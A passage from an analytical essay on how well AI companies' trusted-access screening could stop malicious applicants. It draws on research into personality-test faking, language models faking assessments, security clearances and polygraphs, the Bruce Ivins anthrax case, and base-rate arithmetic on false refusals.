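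In hiring, this reply is strongest when there are many applicants for each job. A screen for AI access would more likely refuse a small group with the worst scores and admit everyone else. Ordinary exaggeration does little damage there, since most of the people who exaggerate would have passed anyway. Faking matters only when it lets in attackers who would otherwise have failed, and they only need to raise their scores to the cut-off.

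A rough calculation shows how much faking could weaken screening. In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 applicants are attackers. Suppose a test excludes the lowest-scoring 5% of honest applicants, or about 500 people. Assume also that scores follow a bell curve and that attackers, if they answered as frankly as everyone else, would average two standard deviations below the rest. Research on ordinary misconduct gives no reason to expect a gap nearly that large.

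- If attackers fake no more than honest applicants do, the test catches about six of the ten.
- If they gain an extra 0.75, about what coaching added in the experiment with 192 people, it catches three or four.
- If they gain an extra 1.5, it catches about one.

The 500 honest people lose access in every case. If a researcher checked how well the scores of all 10,000 applicants predicted ordinary misconduct, they would notice nothing wrong, because ten people's answers barely affect the result. A test could therefore keep the average validity its defenders cite and still be nearly useless against attackers.

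Attackers also have more time to prepare than most job applicants. A hospital's security engineer might fill in the questionnaire between meetings and, after a bad week, admit that she loses her temper. An attacker can spend working hours preparing answers to the same questionnaire. The virologist with a grudge would barely need to prepare, since she was honest until last spring and remembers how an honest virologist would answer.

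### Second attempts and rumours

The best evidence on what determined applicants do comes from a large American retailer. *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking* (2011) covers 32,311 people who took an online personality test for managerial jobs there over several years. Some applicants answered only with 1s and 5s, the most extreme options, which hardly anyone would do sincerely. Over time this became more common among applicants who already worked for the company but not among outsiders, probably because staff spread a rumour about how to pass.

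Some internal applicants failed and chose to retake the test. Their scores rose substantially, and they used the all-extremes pattern more often than applicants in general. They may have learned from failing, heard the rumour in the meantime, or wanted the job more than others.

Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If it added a personality test to its checks, an attacker who failed could retake it with a better idea of what to say. Security researchers also talk to each other online, so a fixed set of questions would probably not stay secret for long. A company could refuse all retests, but then an honest person who had misread a question would be shut out for good.

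The retailer later added a warning against faking that appeared during the test. Faking had been growing as the rumour spread, and the warning seems to have slowed it. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the change, but a warning could plausibly deter people who want to keep working for the company. Attackers have less to lose, so it may deter them less. It might even make honest applicants describe themselves more modestly while attackers kept faking, which would give attackers a larger advantage.

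### Lie scales and forced choices

Test publishers have long tried to catch fakers with social-desirability scales, or lie scales, which are sets of questions about virtues that almost nobody has. Someone who claims never to have told a lie or been annoyed with a friend scores high, and the employer treats the rest of their answers with suspicion.

Lie scales can flag honest applicants, because some people really are unusually good, or sincerely think they are. Hogrefe notes that high scores correlate with genuine emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness, so a company that refused high scorers would refuse some of its most trustworthy applicants. Researchers have also tried using lie scales to correct a person's other scores, and often found that predictions got no better or got worse. Hogrefe sells tests, so its frankness about the weaknesses of a standard safeguard is more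 persuasive. Lie scales work worst on people who have been coached, and an attacker could easily be one of them.

The overclaiming questionnaire asks people how familiar they are with a list of things, some of which don't exist, and counts how often they claim to know the fake ones. It does detect a tendency to boast. But more intelligent people also tend to overclaim more, so the questionnaire could count against able applicants. An attacker with no need to boast could also pass by answering truthfully.

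Forced-choice questions are designed to prevent faking rather than catch it. People choose between statements that sound about equally good, such as "I finish things early" and "I stay calm when plans change", instead of rating one statement at a time. Since neither is the obviously right answer, people may as well tell the truth.

Forced-choice questions probably work less well than they first appear to. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019) pooled studies that compared scores when little was at stake with scores when a lot was, and found an overall inflation of only 0.06. However, one study of more than 120,000 people dominates that figure, and its "honest" group had apparently not been told that their answers were for research only. Many of them probably thought the test counted, so both groups may have been trying to look good. Inflation is also larger on the traits that matter most for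 the job. A later analysis that left this study out still found only modest faking by real applicants overall, but their conscientiousness scores were about 0.35 higher, not far below the 0.45 that Birkeland and colleagues found mostly with ordinary questions.

Some forced-choice tests also can't show whether one applicant is more honest than another, which is the comparison screening requires. If people must rank every statement, a high score on one trait forces a low score on another, so the result shows only which of a person's own traits are strongest. Test designers can avoid this with other formats and scoring methods.

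Forced-choice questions about malicious intent would be harder to write, because the method depends on pairing statements that look equally attractive, and almost nothing looks as bad as wanting to hurt people. A designer could pair milder statements about resentment or revenge with other unflattering ones, but the less closely the questions relate to an actual attack, the less useful the answers are for predicting one.

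### Could an interviewer tell?

Interviews may not catch applicants who lie, even though many people would trust a conversation more than a questionnaire. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which 24,483 people judged, without special equipment or training, whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

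Among the same 10,000 applicants, interviewers with this accuracy would wrongly judge about 3,900 honest people to be lying and would catch about five of the ten attackers. Choosing 3,900 applicants at random would catch about four.

Those experiments only partly resemble an interview about AI access. Many of the lies were about small matters, the people telling them had little to lose, and the judges usually had only the person's words and manner to go on. A real interviewer can read an applicant's file and ask about it. Hogrefe makes a similar point about questionnaires, where an answer to "How many hours of overtime did you work last month?" is harder to fake than a general claim to take on extra work, because somebody could check it.

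An interviewer who knows the field could probably expose an impostor by asking about a recent project and then calling the client. This works for skills and work history because they leave evidence to check, but intentions may not. A malicious tester with real experience can describe his projects truthfully. Security agencies have tried to detect bad intentions with long background investigations and polygraphs.

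### When a model answers for the applicant

Until recently, job applicants who wanted to fake their answers had to work out for themselves what an employer wanted, which put bad liars at a disadvantage. *Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2023) tested whether a language model could fake the answers for them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and a writing tool called Jasper took two personality tests, one that people find easy to fake and one that they find harder. On the easy test, most of the models did as well as people or better, and GPT-4 beat 99.6% of the students it was compared with. Most of the models had more trouble with the harder test, but GPT-4 still beat 91.8% of the students.

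The same researchers and several others later got a more mixed result in *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025). They ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 attempts by ChatGPT. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently beat the adults, who may be better than students at guessing what employers want. Coaching made little difference to anyone's score on a lie scale, but it reduced ChatGPT's overclaiming, enough, according to Hogrefe, to remove any meaningful difference between ChatGPT and the people who were faking.

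A model may make an applicant look better than they are without being asked to. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models varying numbers of personality questions at a time. Once the models had seen enough questions to infer that they were taking a personality test, every model's answers shifted towards desirable traits, such as more extraversion and less neuroticism.

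Some early results suggested that certain tests were safe. Hogrefe reports that in another study by Phillips and Robie, models struggled with questions about integrity, and that forced choices between whole phrases were harder for both models and people. *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* (Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf, 2024) found that GPT-4 scored above the 90th percentile on verbal reasoning but did extremely badly at completing number series. These models are now several generations old, so a company shouldn't design a screen around their weaknesses.

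Hickman and colleagues also explain why models matter more for cheating on ability tests than on personality tests. To cheat on an ability test, an applicant used to need a clever friend who was willing and available, but now a model can help instead. Applicants could already fake a personality test without help, since anyone can tick "strongly agree". A model makes their faking more skilled and consistent, which probably helps clumsy fakers most. A capable attacker gains less because they could already fake well.

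### Have real applicants started using models?

If cheating with AI models were common, applicants' scores should have jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool looked for a jump on two ability tests and one personality test that employers commonly use. They found changes close to zero, some up and some down. They also checked whether age made a difference, because younger people use chatbots more, and concluded that there was no meaningful support for widespread cheating. Deeper Signals, a company that sells assessments, says the data covered more than a million applicants over the 27 months before and after the release.

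This is good evidence against the more alarmed predictions, at least up to early 2025, when those 27 months ended. In surveys that Hogrefe cites, between 29% and 38% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI on a recruitment test, but most of them evidently hadn't done so in a way that raised scores. Agents that can work through a web page on their own have since made using AI on a test easier.

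But the finding offers almost no reassurance for access screening, because a study of averages can't detect cheating by the few people a company is trying to stop, even if it shows that most applicants aren't cheating. If one applicant in a hundred used a model and gained a full standard deviation, the average would rise by 0.01 standard deviations, which Dabdoub and Pool would rightly call negligible. If only the ten attackers among 10,000 applicants did so, it would rise by 0.001.

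Companies could try to detect AI use from how an applicant takes a test, since online systems can record long pauses and switches to another browser tab. Hogrefe, whose software records these signs, warns that they are never conclusive and that AI agents may leave different traces from a person copying and pasting. An honest applicant could look suspicious after pausing to answer the door, and an attacker could avoid switching tabs by consulting a model on a second device.

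Phillips and Robie suggest time limits, or browsers that block other programs. In the experiment with 192 people, a time limit had no significant effect on how well they faked. It might hinder someone who has to type each question into a chatbot, but it would hardly affect a fast AI agent. A locked browser, like tab-watching, doesn't stop an applicant from using a phone.

Supervising the test is more reliable. A company could require applicants to take it at a centre where staff check passports and take phones away, as some professional exams do. This might be affordable for Anthropic's highest tier, but not for everyone who wants to analyse malware. Supervision would stop applicants from using a model during the test, but they could still practise with one beforehand, and the research on coaching suggests that this may be enough to pass.

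The written statements that Anthropic and OpenAI already ask for are the more immediate problem. A vague or clumsy description may once have been a small warning sign, but anyone can now use a model to write a fluent, technically plausible one in seconds. Many honest applicants will do the same, especially if English isn't their first language, so reviewers can't treat polished prose as suspicious. They would learn more by calling a named client to ask whether the work exists.

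## What does the record of security vetting show?

Governments have spent decades vetting people for access to secrets, nuclear weapons and deadly pathogens. Their problem resembles an AI company's more than a retailer's does, because they too are looking for a very few people who could do enormous harm. They can also use fingerprints, police databases and sometimes medical records, which an AI company can't easily get from a stranger on the internet. If vetting can identify dangerous people anywhere, it should do so in these government programs.

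### Three ways to vet an insider

The security risk assessment is the lightest of the American checks. People must pass it before they can work unescorted with "select agents". These are pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin, that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. An applicant sends fingerprints to the FBI, along with a form that has a direct question about each thing that would rule them out. A specialist then searches criminal, immigration and national-security databases.

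The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, lists the grounds for refusal in its report *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). They include a serious criminal charge or conviction, illegal drug use, being in the country unlawfully, commitment to a mental institution, and reasonable suspicion of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Slides the FBI presented in 2009 quote a clause in the law that limits the check to the "sole purpose" of finding out whether an applicant falls into a barred category. A specialist who found an applicant alarming for some other reason would have no grounds to fail him, although the laboratory could still keep him out.

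A security clearance investigation, which the government requires before someone handles classified information, goes much further. Besides crime and terrorism, investigators look at debts, drinking, personal conduct, psychological conditions, foreign contacts and past breaches of security rules, partly to judge whether the person is vulnerable to bribery or blackmail.

Personnel reliability programmes, which began in nuclear and chemical weapons work, combine screening with continuing supervision. A programme may include a clearance, a medical examination, psychological tests, a credit check and a polygraph. After admission, staff face random drug tests and repeat assessments, and must report their own problems and any worrying behaviour by colleagues. At laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, the medical and behavioural screening alone can take two months or more, according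 to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. *An Investigation of Insider Threat Mitigation Based on EEG Signal Classification* describes a similar system at nuclear power plants, where a worker's immediate supervisor reviews and reports aberrant behaviour every year.

| | Security risk assessment | Security clearance | Personnel reliability programme |
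|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is this person in a barred category? | Could this person be disloyal, careless or open to pressure? | Is this person still fit to be trusted? |
| Main evidence | A form, fingerprints and government databases | The same kinds of records, plus finances, conduct and contacts | Often a clearance, plus medical, psychological and drug tests |
| Usual time | About a month in 2009 | Months | Months |
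| Afterwards | Alerts about arrests, repeat database checks, renewal every three years | Periodic renewal | Continuous monitoring by supervisors and colleagues |

The identity checks in AI companies' trusted-access programmes most resemble the security risk assessment, but they don't use the government's databases. OpenAI's terms for biology borrow a little from reliability programmes, since they rely partly on the employer to monitor its own staff.

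### Few people fail

In *Strengthening Security and Oversight of Biological Research Laboratories*, Roberts (2009), an assistant director of the FBI, gave the US Senate figures for the first six years of vetting people for access to dangerous pathogens. The bureau had completed 32,742 assessments and restricted 208 people, or about 0.6%. The rate is still low. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with these pathogens, granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. It has refused 10 to 30 people a year since 2015.

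Of the 18, seven were in the United States unlawfully, six had a serious criminal conviction and three used illegal drugs. One was under indictment, and a court or other authority had ruled on the remaining person's mental condition. None of the listed reasons involved terrorism or spying. Four people appealed, and all four lost.

NSABB took the low refusal rate as a sign that laboratories weed out unsuitable people beforehand, or that the checks deter them from applying. Either may be true, but the rate would also be low if nobody dangerous had applied, or if the dangerous applicants had clean records and passed. The 18 refusals don't settle the question, because nobody knows what those people would have done with access. A lapsed visa, for example, doesn't obviously make a biologist more likely to poison anyone.

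The absence of disasters is also hard to interpret. The programme reports that since it began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no known illness or death among the general public. This is reassuring about safety, but NSABB thought insider attacks were probably very rare anyway, so 20 years without such harm is roughly what one would expect with or without the vetting.

Vetting has missed people. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that the people accused or convicted in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had passed screening. A clearance therefore can't be treated as proof of good intentions. These cases don't give a failure rate, though, because they leave out everyone whom screening kept away.

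### Bruce Ivins

The best-known vetting failure, if the FBI is right, led to the anthrax attacks of 2001. In the weeks after 11 September, somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making at least 17 others ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a Secret clearance who had worked at the Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him.

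A federal judge then authorised a group of nine, the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, to study Ivins' sealed psychiatric records and the FBI's files. Its 285-page report came out in March 2011, and Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) summarises the findings. Ivins had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978, two years before he started at Fort Detrick. He was obsessed with the college sorority Kappa Kappa Gamma and had broken into some of its buildings. He stalked women, was preoccupied with two of his laboratory technicians, and drove long distances at night to post packages under false names. The panel thought he had sent the letters partly for revenge and partly to rescue his research on anthrax vaccines.

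The Army could have learned much of this. Ronald Schouten, a Harvard psychiatrist who served on the panel, described the missed warnings at a seminar covered in Gustavson's *Risky Business* for NTI. On clearance forms, Ivins had put question marks next to questions about depression and multiple personality disorder, and nobody asked him what he meant. emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a sceptical blog post about the panel, dates one such form to 1987. Ivins' therapists had also sent letters that should have raised concern, but officials never read them because of their "length and illegibility". According to Schouten, Ivins had a hit list, and therapists described him as one of the "creepiest" patients they had seen.

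*2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (Ryan, 2011) reports the panel's conclusion that information about Ivins' disqualifying behaviour was "readily available in the medical record". Gregory Saathoff, the psychiatrist who chaired the panel, said that Ivins would have lost his clearance in 1980 if officials had known about his history. FBI investigators suspected Ivins by 2004, but they did not question any of his mental health providers until July 2008, when he was in hospital against his will. It is unclear why he kept his clearance so long. A lawyer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* suggested that the FBI might not have wanted to alert him.

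Going by the panel's published account, a thorough clearance investigation could have stopped Ivins, but a security risk assessment probably couldn't have. He was not caught for his burglaries, and nothing in the account clearly puts him in a barred category until the last weeks of his life, when he was hospitalized against his will. This matters for AI companies because their checks are much more like the risk assessment.

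### Was it him?

No court tested the case against Ivins, and some of his colleagues at Fort Detrick have defended his innocence. The FBI had already spent months focusing on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who later received a $4.6 million settlement over leaks about him.

The panel's independence is also open to question. Saathoff, who proposed the panel, was a longtime FBI consultant and had worked on the investigation. The FBI supplied the case files and paid $38,000 in expenses, although Saathoff said no agency had reviewed or altered the report. In *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*, published in The Hospitalist, the forensic psychiatrist Annette Hanson criticises the panel's reasoning. The panel claimed to have started with no view on Ivins's guilt, then concluded that he was guilty, partly from his psychological disposition. Hanson points out that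 most jurisdictions don't admit a psychological profile as evidence of guilt.

The physical evidence leaves room for doubt too. According to *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011), Ivins acknowledged that he was the sole custodian of the flask that held the anthrax used in the attacks. But other people may have had access to the institute's stocks. PBS's *Secret Reports* describes two security reviews which found that personnel lists still included dozens of former employees, and that Fort Detrick let new staff work with deadly germs before their background checks were complete. A National Academies committee reviewed the FBI's biological, physical and chemical evidence, but not its psychological work or traditional forensics. It concluded that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from.

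If Ivins mailed the anthrax letters, the Army missed warning signs in its own records. If he didn't, the case is stronger evidence against screening for intent, because nine experts had all his records and still found them persuasive evidence of an innocent man's guilt. Hindsight makes this kind of error easy, since night drives and odd hobbies look sinister once someone is a suspect. The panel did not have the files of other eccentric people at Fort Detrick who never hurt anyone to compare with his.

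Burglary, stalking and a hit list are much rarer and more alarming than a history of depression, so something in the records could have helped. An investigator who telephoned the therapists in 1987 might well have had good grounds to keep Ivins away from anthrax, whether or not he would ever have attacked anyone. But the Army employed Ivins, and he had signed several releases of medical information during his career. An AI company has no such releases, and its online form would probably not accept a question mark as an answer.

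### The biosecurity board's advice

Two years before the panel reported, NSABB advised against a full personnel reliability programme for every American laboratory with select agents. The board had looked at programmes run by the Army, the Department of Energy and others, and found little evidence that their extra assessments could identify people who posed an insider threat.

NSABB began by listing the qualities it wanted in staff, such as emotional stability, sound judgement, no history of professional misconduct and no vulnerability to coercion. It thought the list was reasonable, but found some of the qualities extremely hard to measure, and could not tell whether they predicted that someone wouldn't misuse a pathogen. It then went through the common tests:

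- Psychological tests are good at finding major mental disorders. Finding a person with malevolent intent seemed to the board "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult".
- Credit checks tell an employer who is in debt, but graduate students and tenured professors have such different finances that the board called the checks "essentially meaningless" as a measure of vulnerability.
- Medical examinations help to show whether someone can work safely in protective equipment. The board found no evidence that they guard against insiders.

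The board feared that intrusive vetting would push vaccine research abroad or drive away talented young scientists, who can choose other subjects. It also doubted how much vetting could achieve when most select agents occur in nature, where an attacker can collect them without anyone's approval. AI companies face a similar problem whenever an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one.

In *Lessons not learned*, Derrin Culp disagrees with NSABB's advice and argues that microbiologists should face the same kind of scrutiny as scientists who work with nuclear weapons. Culp points out that an insider carried out America's most notorious biosecurity breach. NSABB's position does have a gap, because the board was judging whether assessments work in general and nobody had briefed it on how the Army had vetted Ivins, whose case had prompted the question.

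NSABB doubted that a test could find a hidden attacker among normal-looking scientists, while the Ivins panel complained that officials had ignored specific warnings about one man. They could both be right, in which case a government would gain more by following up the warnings it already has than by adding another questionnaire. After the anthrax investigation, the Defense Department tightened its rules and the Army set up a comprehensive programme for its own laboratories, as *Pathogen Security* recounts, but adopting these measures doesn't show whether they would catch the next attacker.

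### The polygraph

Some agencies also use the polygraph, which records physical responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence at length in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

The committee found 57 studies good enough to use in measuring accuracy, though it considered most of them weak. Fifty were laboratory studies, typically with about 48 participants, many of them students or military trainees who lied or told the truth about a mock crime. Seven used real cases from police or examiners' files.

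To compare the studies, the committee calculated an accuracy index, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. An index of 0.86 means roughly that a randomly chosen liar would have a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen honest person 86% of the time. The share of people the test judges correctly can differ from 86%, because it also depends on where the examiner sets the threshold and how many people are lying. The median index was well above chance, at 0.86 in the laboratory studies and 0.89 in the field, but the results varied a lot. Among studies in which about 10% of honest people were wrongly judged deceptive, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

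The committee thought that real accuracy was probably lower, especially in security screening. In almost all the studies, examiners asked about one specific event, such as whether a person had stolen a particular item. A screener has no specific event to ask about, so the questions are vague. Someone asked about ever having mishandled secret information may not know whether leaving a computer unlocked during a trip to the bathroom counts. Screening job applicants is harder still, because the examiner must predict future conduct from past conduct of a different kind. The committee also worried about countermeasures, because people can deliberately alter every response the polygraph measures, and a trained spy has good reason to learn how.

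In its main example, the committee assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than the evidence supported for screening, and imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. An agency could set the test to catch most of the spies or to wrongly flag few of the loyal staff.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
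| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the first setting, about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. At the second, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. An agency could truthfully advertise the 99.5% figure, but a test that passed everyone would classify about 99.9% of employees correctly.

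This arithmetic applies to any test, polygraph or not, that has the same accuracy and is used on the same mix of people. An index of 0.90 is generous, though. An integrity questionnaire with a validity coefficient of 0.42, for example, would have an index of only about 0.74 if half the people tested were wrongdoers and scores followed a bell curve.

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It compared the polygraph with medical screening, where a doctor can follow up a worrying result with a more accurate test. Security agencies have no such test for spying, so the council advised any agency that used polygraphs to treat a failed one as a reason to investigate, never to punish.

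The committee saw some value in the polygraph as a deterrent. People who believe it works may confess or never apply. But if managers trust the test so much that they relax other precautions, a spy who passes becomes harder to catch. The Department of Energy, which has nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut the number of employees covered by its programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces false alarms, but at the committee's more sensitive setting, roughly 400 of 2,500 loyal employees would still fail.

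### Checklists for violent extremists

Threat assessors have instead studied people who have already turned to violence to find warning signs. VERA-2R, one of the best-known tools, guides a trained assessor through indicators such as a person's beliefs, intentions and capability. Another, TRAP-18, lists 18 warning signs, eight about recent behaviour and ten about longer-term background. Both tools are meant to help a professional organise what is already known about a person who has caused concern, and neither calculates the probability that the person will attack.

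There is little evidence that these tools can predict violence. Studies of TRAP-18 have mostly looked back at known attackers, often only a few dozen, and counted how many of the signs they had shown. The more useful studies add a comparison group of people who worried the authorities but did not attack. Some signs seem more common among the attackers, but the samples are so small that a handful of cases could change the result. Research on VERA-2R has focused more on whether different assessors give the same person similar ratings, which doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

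Both tools are also used on people who have already come to the attention of the police, an intelligence agency or a prison. A sign that separates attackers from other suspects might help decide whom to watch, but it could be common among the thousands of ordinary people who would apply to an AI company. Assessors need a lot of information about a person's recent behaviour, which a passport scan and a project description don't supply.

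There are even fewer biological attacks to learn from, and Hanson thinks profiles of bioterrorists are probably less reliable than most for this reason. The Ivins panel drew confident conclusions from one man's psychology, but Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) states that none of the panel's members believed a bioterrorist profile exists.

### What colleagues can notice

When NSABB asked people who ran secure laboratories what did work, they kept mentioning managers who knew their staff well and teams whose members looked out for each other. This is professional opinion, and the board had no better measurements of whether these practices work than it had for psychological tests. But they might plausibly help, because a colleague of ten years can notice if someone has changed since last month, whereas a test compares her with other people.

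NSABB expected most worrying behaviour to have an ordinary cause, such as a divorce or a death in the family. Laboratories that notice it early can offer help, or take someone off dangerous work for a while, without having to decide whether the person is an attacker, which is the much harder judgement a screener has to make. This depends on people being willing to speak up, and the board warned that students may be reluctant to report a senior scientist. Too much surveillance can also erode trust and discourage people from reporting concerns, according to *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*.

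Supervision has limits. Ivins worked at Fort Detrick for 28 years, and most of his colleagues thought he was a harmless eccentric who juggled at parties and wrote poems for people who were leaving. If the panel is right, he hid his obsessions from people who saw him nearly every day.

Still, supervisors may notice something that a one-off remote check would miss. The FBI flags the fingerprints of people it has approved to work with pathogens, so it automatically learns of an arrest anywhere in the country. In 2009 it was also checking their names against terrorism watchlists and other databases about every six months. An AI company could repeat its own list checks and ask employers to confirm that users still work there, but it has never met those users and would not normally hear if one were arrested.

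People can also change after they pass a check. If the virologist with a grudge had passed one a year before her institute closed her programme, her approval could still be valid today. A colleague might have noticed since then that she had stopped coming to lunch or talked about little except the people who had wronged her. A freelance security researcher who works from home may have no colleagues around to notice such changes, and the AI company would see only what he typed.

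## How many attackers would an imperfect screen stop, and at what cost?

Every check described so far makes mistakes. The earlier examples had 10 attackers among 10,000 applicants, but attackers may well be rarer. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted capability and 10 of them are attackers, a base rate of 0.01%. Suppose also that the company's screen catches 80% of attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else.

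- Of the 10 attackers, the screen stops 8 and misses 2.
- Of the 99,990 legitimate applicants, it turns away about 5,000.
- Of the roughly 5,008 people it refuses, 8 are attackers, or about one in 626.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. It divides the share of applicants who are attackers and fail by the share who fail for any reason:

(0.80 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) = 0.00008 ÷ 0.050075 ≈ 0.0016

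Before the screen, the odds that an applicant is an attacker are 1 to 9,999. An attacker is 16 times as likely to fail as an honest person (80% ÷ 5%), so failing raises the odds to 16 to 9,999, or about 1 to 625. For a refused applicant to be as likely an attacker as not, attackers would have to be about 10,000 times as likely to fail. To reach that ratio while still catching eight of the ten attackers, a screen could wrongly refuse only eight of the 99,990 honest applicants.

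The screen reduces the share of attackers from one in 10,000 people before screening to about one in 47,500 among those it approves. But a refusal is very weak evidence that the person refused is an attacker.

### What a realistic test would catch

The 80% is invented, and integrity tests would do far worse. To find out how many attackers a test would catch, one first turns its validity coefficient, *r*, into the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations:

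*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

The stricter of the two big reviews of integrity tests found a correlation of 0.32 with misconduct overall, and 0.15 with misconduct measured from employee records. These correlations correspond to gaps of 0.68 (0.64 ÷ 0.947) and 0.30. The earlier calculation about faking used a generous gap of 2.

Next, the company sets a pass mark that refuses 5% of honest applicants. On a bell curve, this mark is 1.65 standard deviations below the honest average. If attackers average 0.68 standard deviations lower than honest applicants, the mark is still 0.97 below the attackers' average, so the screen refuses only about 17% of them. With the smaller gap, it refuses about 9%. Refusing 5% of all applicants at random would stop about 5% of attackers.

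In the first two columns of figures below, every screen wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants. The last column shows what happens if the company insists on stopping eight attackers.

| Screen | Attackers stopped, out of 10 | Honest people refused per attacker stopped | Honest people refused in order to stop 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The imagined screen | 8 | 625 | 5,000 |
| Test with *r* = 0.32 | 1.7 | 3,000 | 57,000 |
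| Test with *r* = 0.15 | 0.9 | 5,600 | 70,000 |
| Refusing at random | 0.5 | 10,000 | 80,000 |

To match the imagined screen, a test would need a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.78. Both reviews' overall estimates are far below that.

The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that half the people in the original studies were wrongdoers. The even split matters because a correlation shrinks when one group is tiny. If an AI company gave the test with the 0.32 correlation to all 100,000 applicants and learned who the attackers were, it would find a correlation of about 0.007, even though the test separated the two groups just as well.

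The conversion also assumes that attackers differ from honest applicants about as much as ordinary rule-breakers do, but they might differ more. If planning an attack were the far end of a scale that runs from taking long lunches to stealing from the till, the ten attackers would be the ten worst people out of 100,000. The test with a correlation of 0.32 would then catch about 35% of them, and the other test about 14%. These results are more hopeful, but both tests would still miss most attackers. The weaker results for theft than for general misconduct are also a reason to doubt that there is a single scale. All these figures leave out any extra faking by attackers.

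### More attackers, more attempts, more checks

Attackers may be more common among applicants than in the general population, because someone planning an attack has a strong reason to apply. If 100 of the 100,000 applicants were attackers, the imagined screen would stop 80 of them, and about one refusal in 63 would be correct. The refusals would look much more reasonable, but the screen would miss 20 attackers instead of 2.

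The true number of attackers could also be lower. CivAI's *How Far Will AI Go?* illustrates the risk by assuming that 0.001% of the people who could carry out a dangerous act would do it. At that rate, the pool would contain one attacker, and about one refusal in 6,250 would be correct. CivAI keeps this share constant while the number of capable people grows from 200,000 in 2026 to 1.5 million in 2028, so the number of would-be attackers rises from 2 to 15. These figures are assumptions, but they show why a company should care about the number of attackers as well as their share.

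An attacker who fails can often try again. If a screen catches 80% of attackers and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries up to five times has about a 67% chance of getting in (1 − 0.8⁵). Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, so five attempts would take four weeks.

Attempts are seldom independent, though. A company that recognises a face or a passport can refuse the same person again, and a poor forgery will probably fail every time. If the result depended entirely on fixed facts about the person, five attempts would give the attacker the same 20% chance as one. But someone who learns from each refusal which document was missing could do better than 67%. Applying to several companies also raises the attacker's chance. With three companies whose screens err independently, the chance that at least one lets the attacker in is 49%.

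A ban on second attempts would hurt honest applicants much more than attackers. If everyone could try twice and the errors were independent, wrong refusals would fall from about 5,000 to about 250, and the number of attackers who got in would rise from 2 to 3.6. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage the extra 1.6 attackers could do.

A company could also combine two independent checks, each as good as the imagined screen. If applicants must pass both, the pair stops 96% of attackers but refuses nearly 10% of honest people. If the company refuses only those who fail both, it stops 64% of attackers and wrongly refuses just 250 people, so one refusal in 40 is correct.

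But real checks tend to miss the same people. A passport, an employer's letter and a publication record are all documents, and the virologist with a grudge passes all three checks because she really is a virologist. A fourth check of this kind would turn away more honest people with incomplete paperwork without making her any less likely to pass. A second check helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence from the first.

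One missed attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. If each of the ten attackers has an independent 20% chance of getting through, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. To have a 50% chance of stopping all ten, the screen would need to catch about 93% of attackers, and to have a 90% chance, about 99%.

The screen can still help, because most people who mean to cause a catastrophe would fail even with a model's help. If an admitted attacker succeeds one time in ten, then without a screen there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten succeeds. The imagined screen lowers that chance to 18%, which is still alarming but a large improvement. The test with a correlation of 0.32 lowers it only to about 58%. The benefit of screening is even clearer for crimes such as ransomware, where the damage from separate attacks adds up.

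### When is a refusal worth it?

A company should refuse an applicant when the chance that they would cause harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, is greater than the benefit lost by refusing. Measuring both in dollars is crude but makes them easier to compare. Suppose a year's access is worth $10,000 to an honest user and the people they protect, and an attacker would do $10 million of damage.

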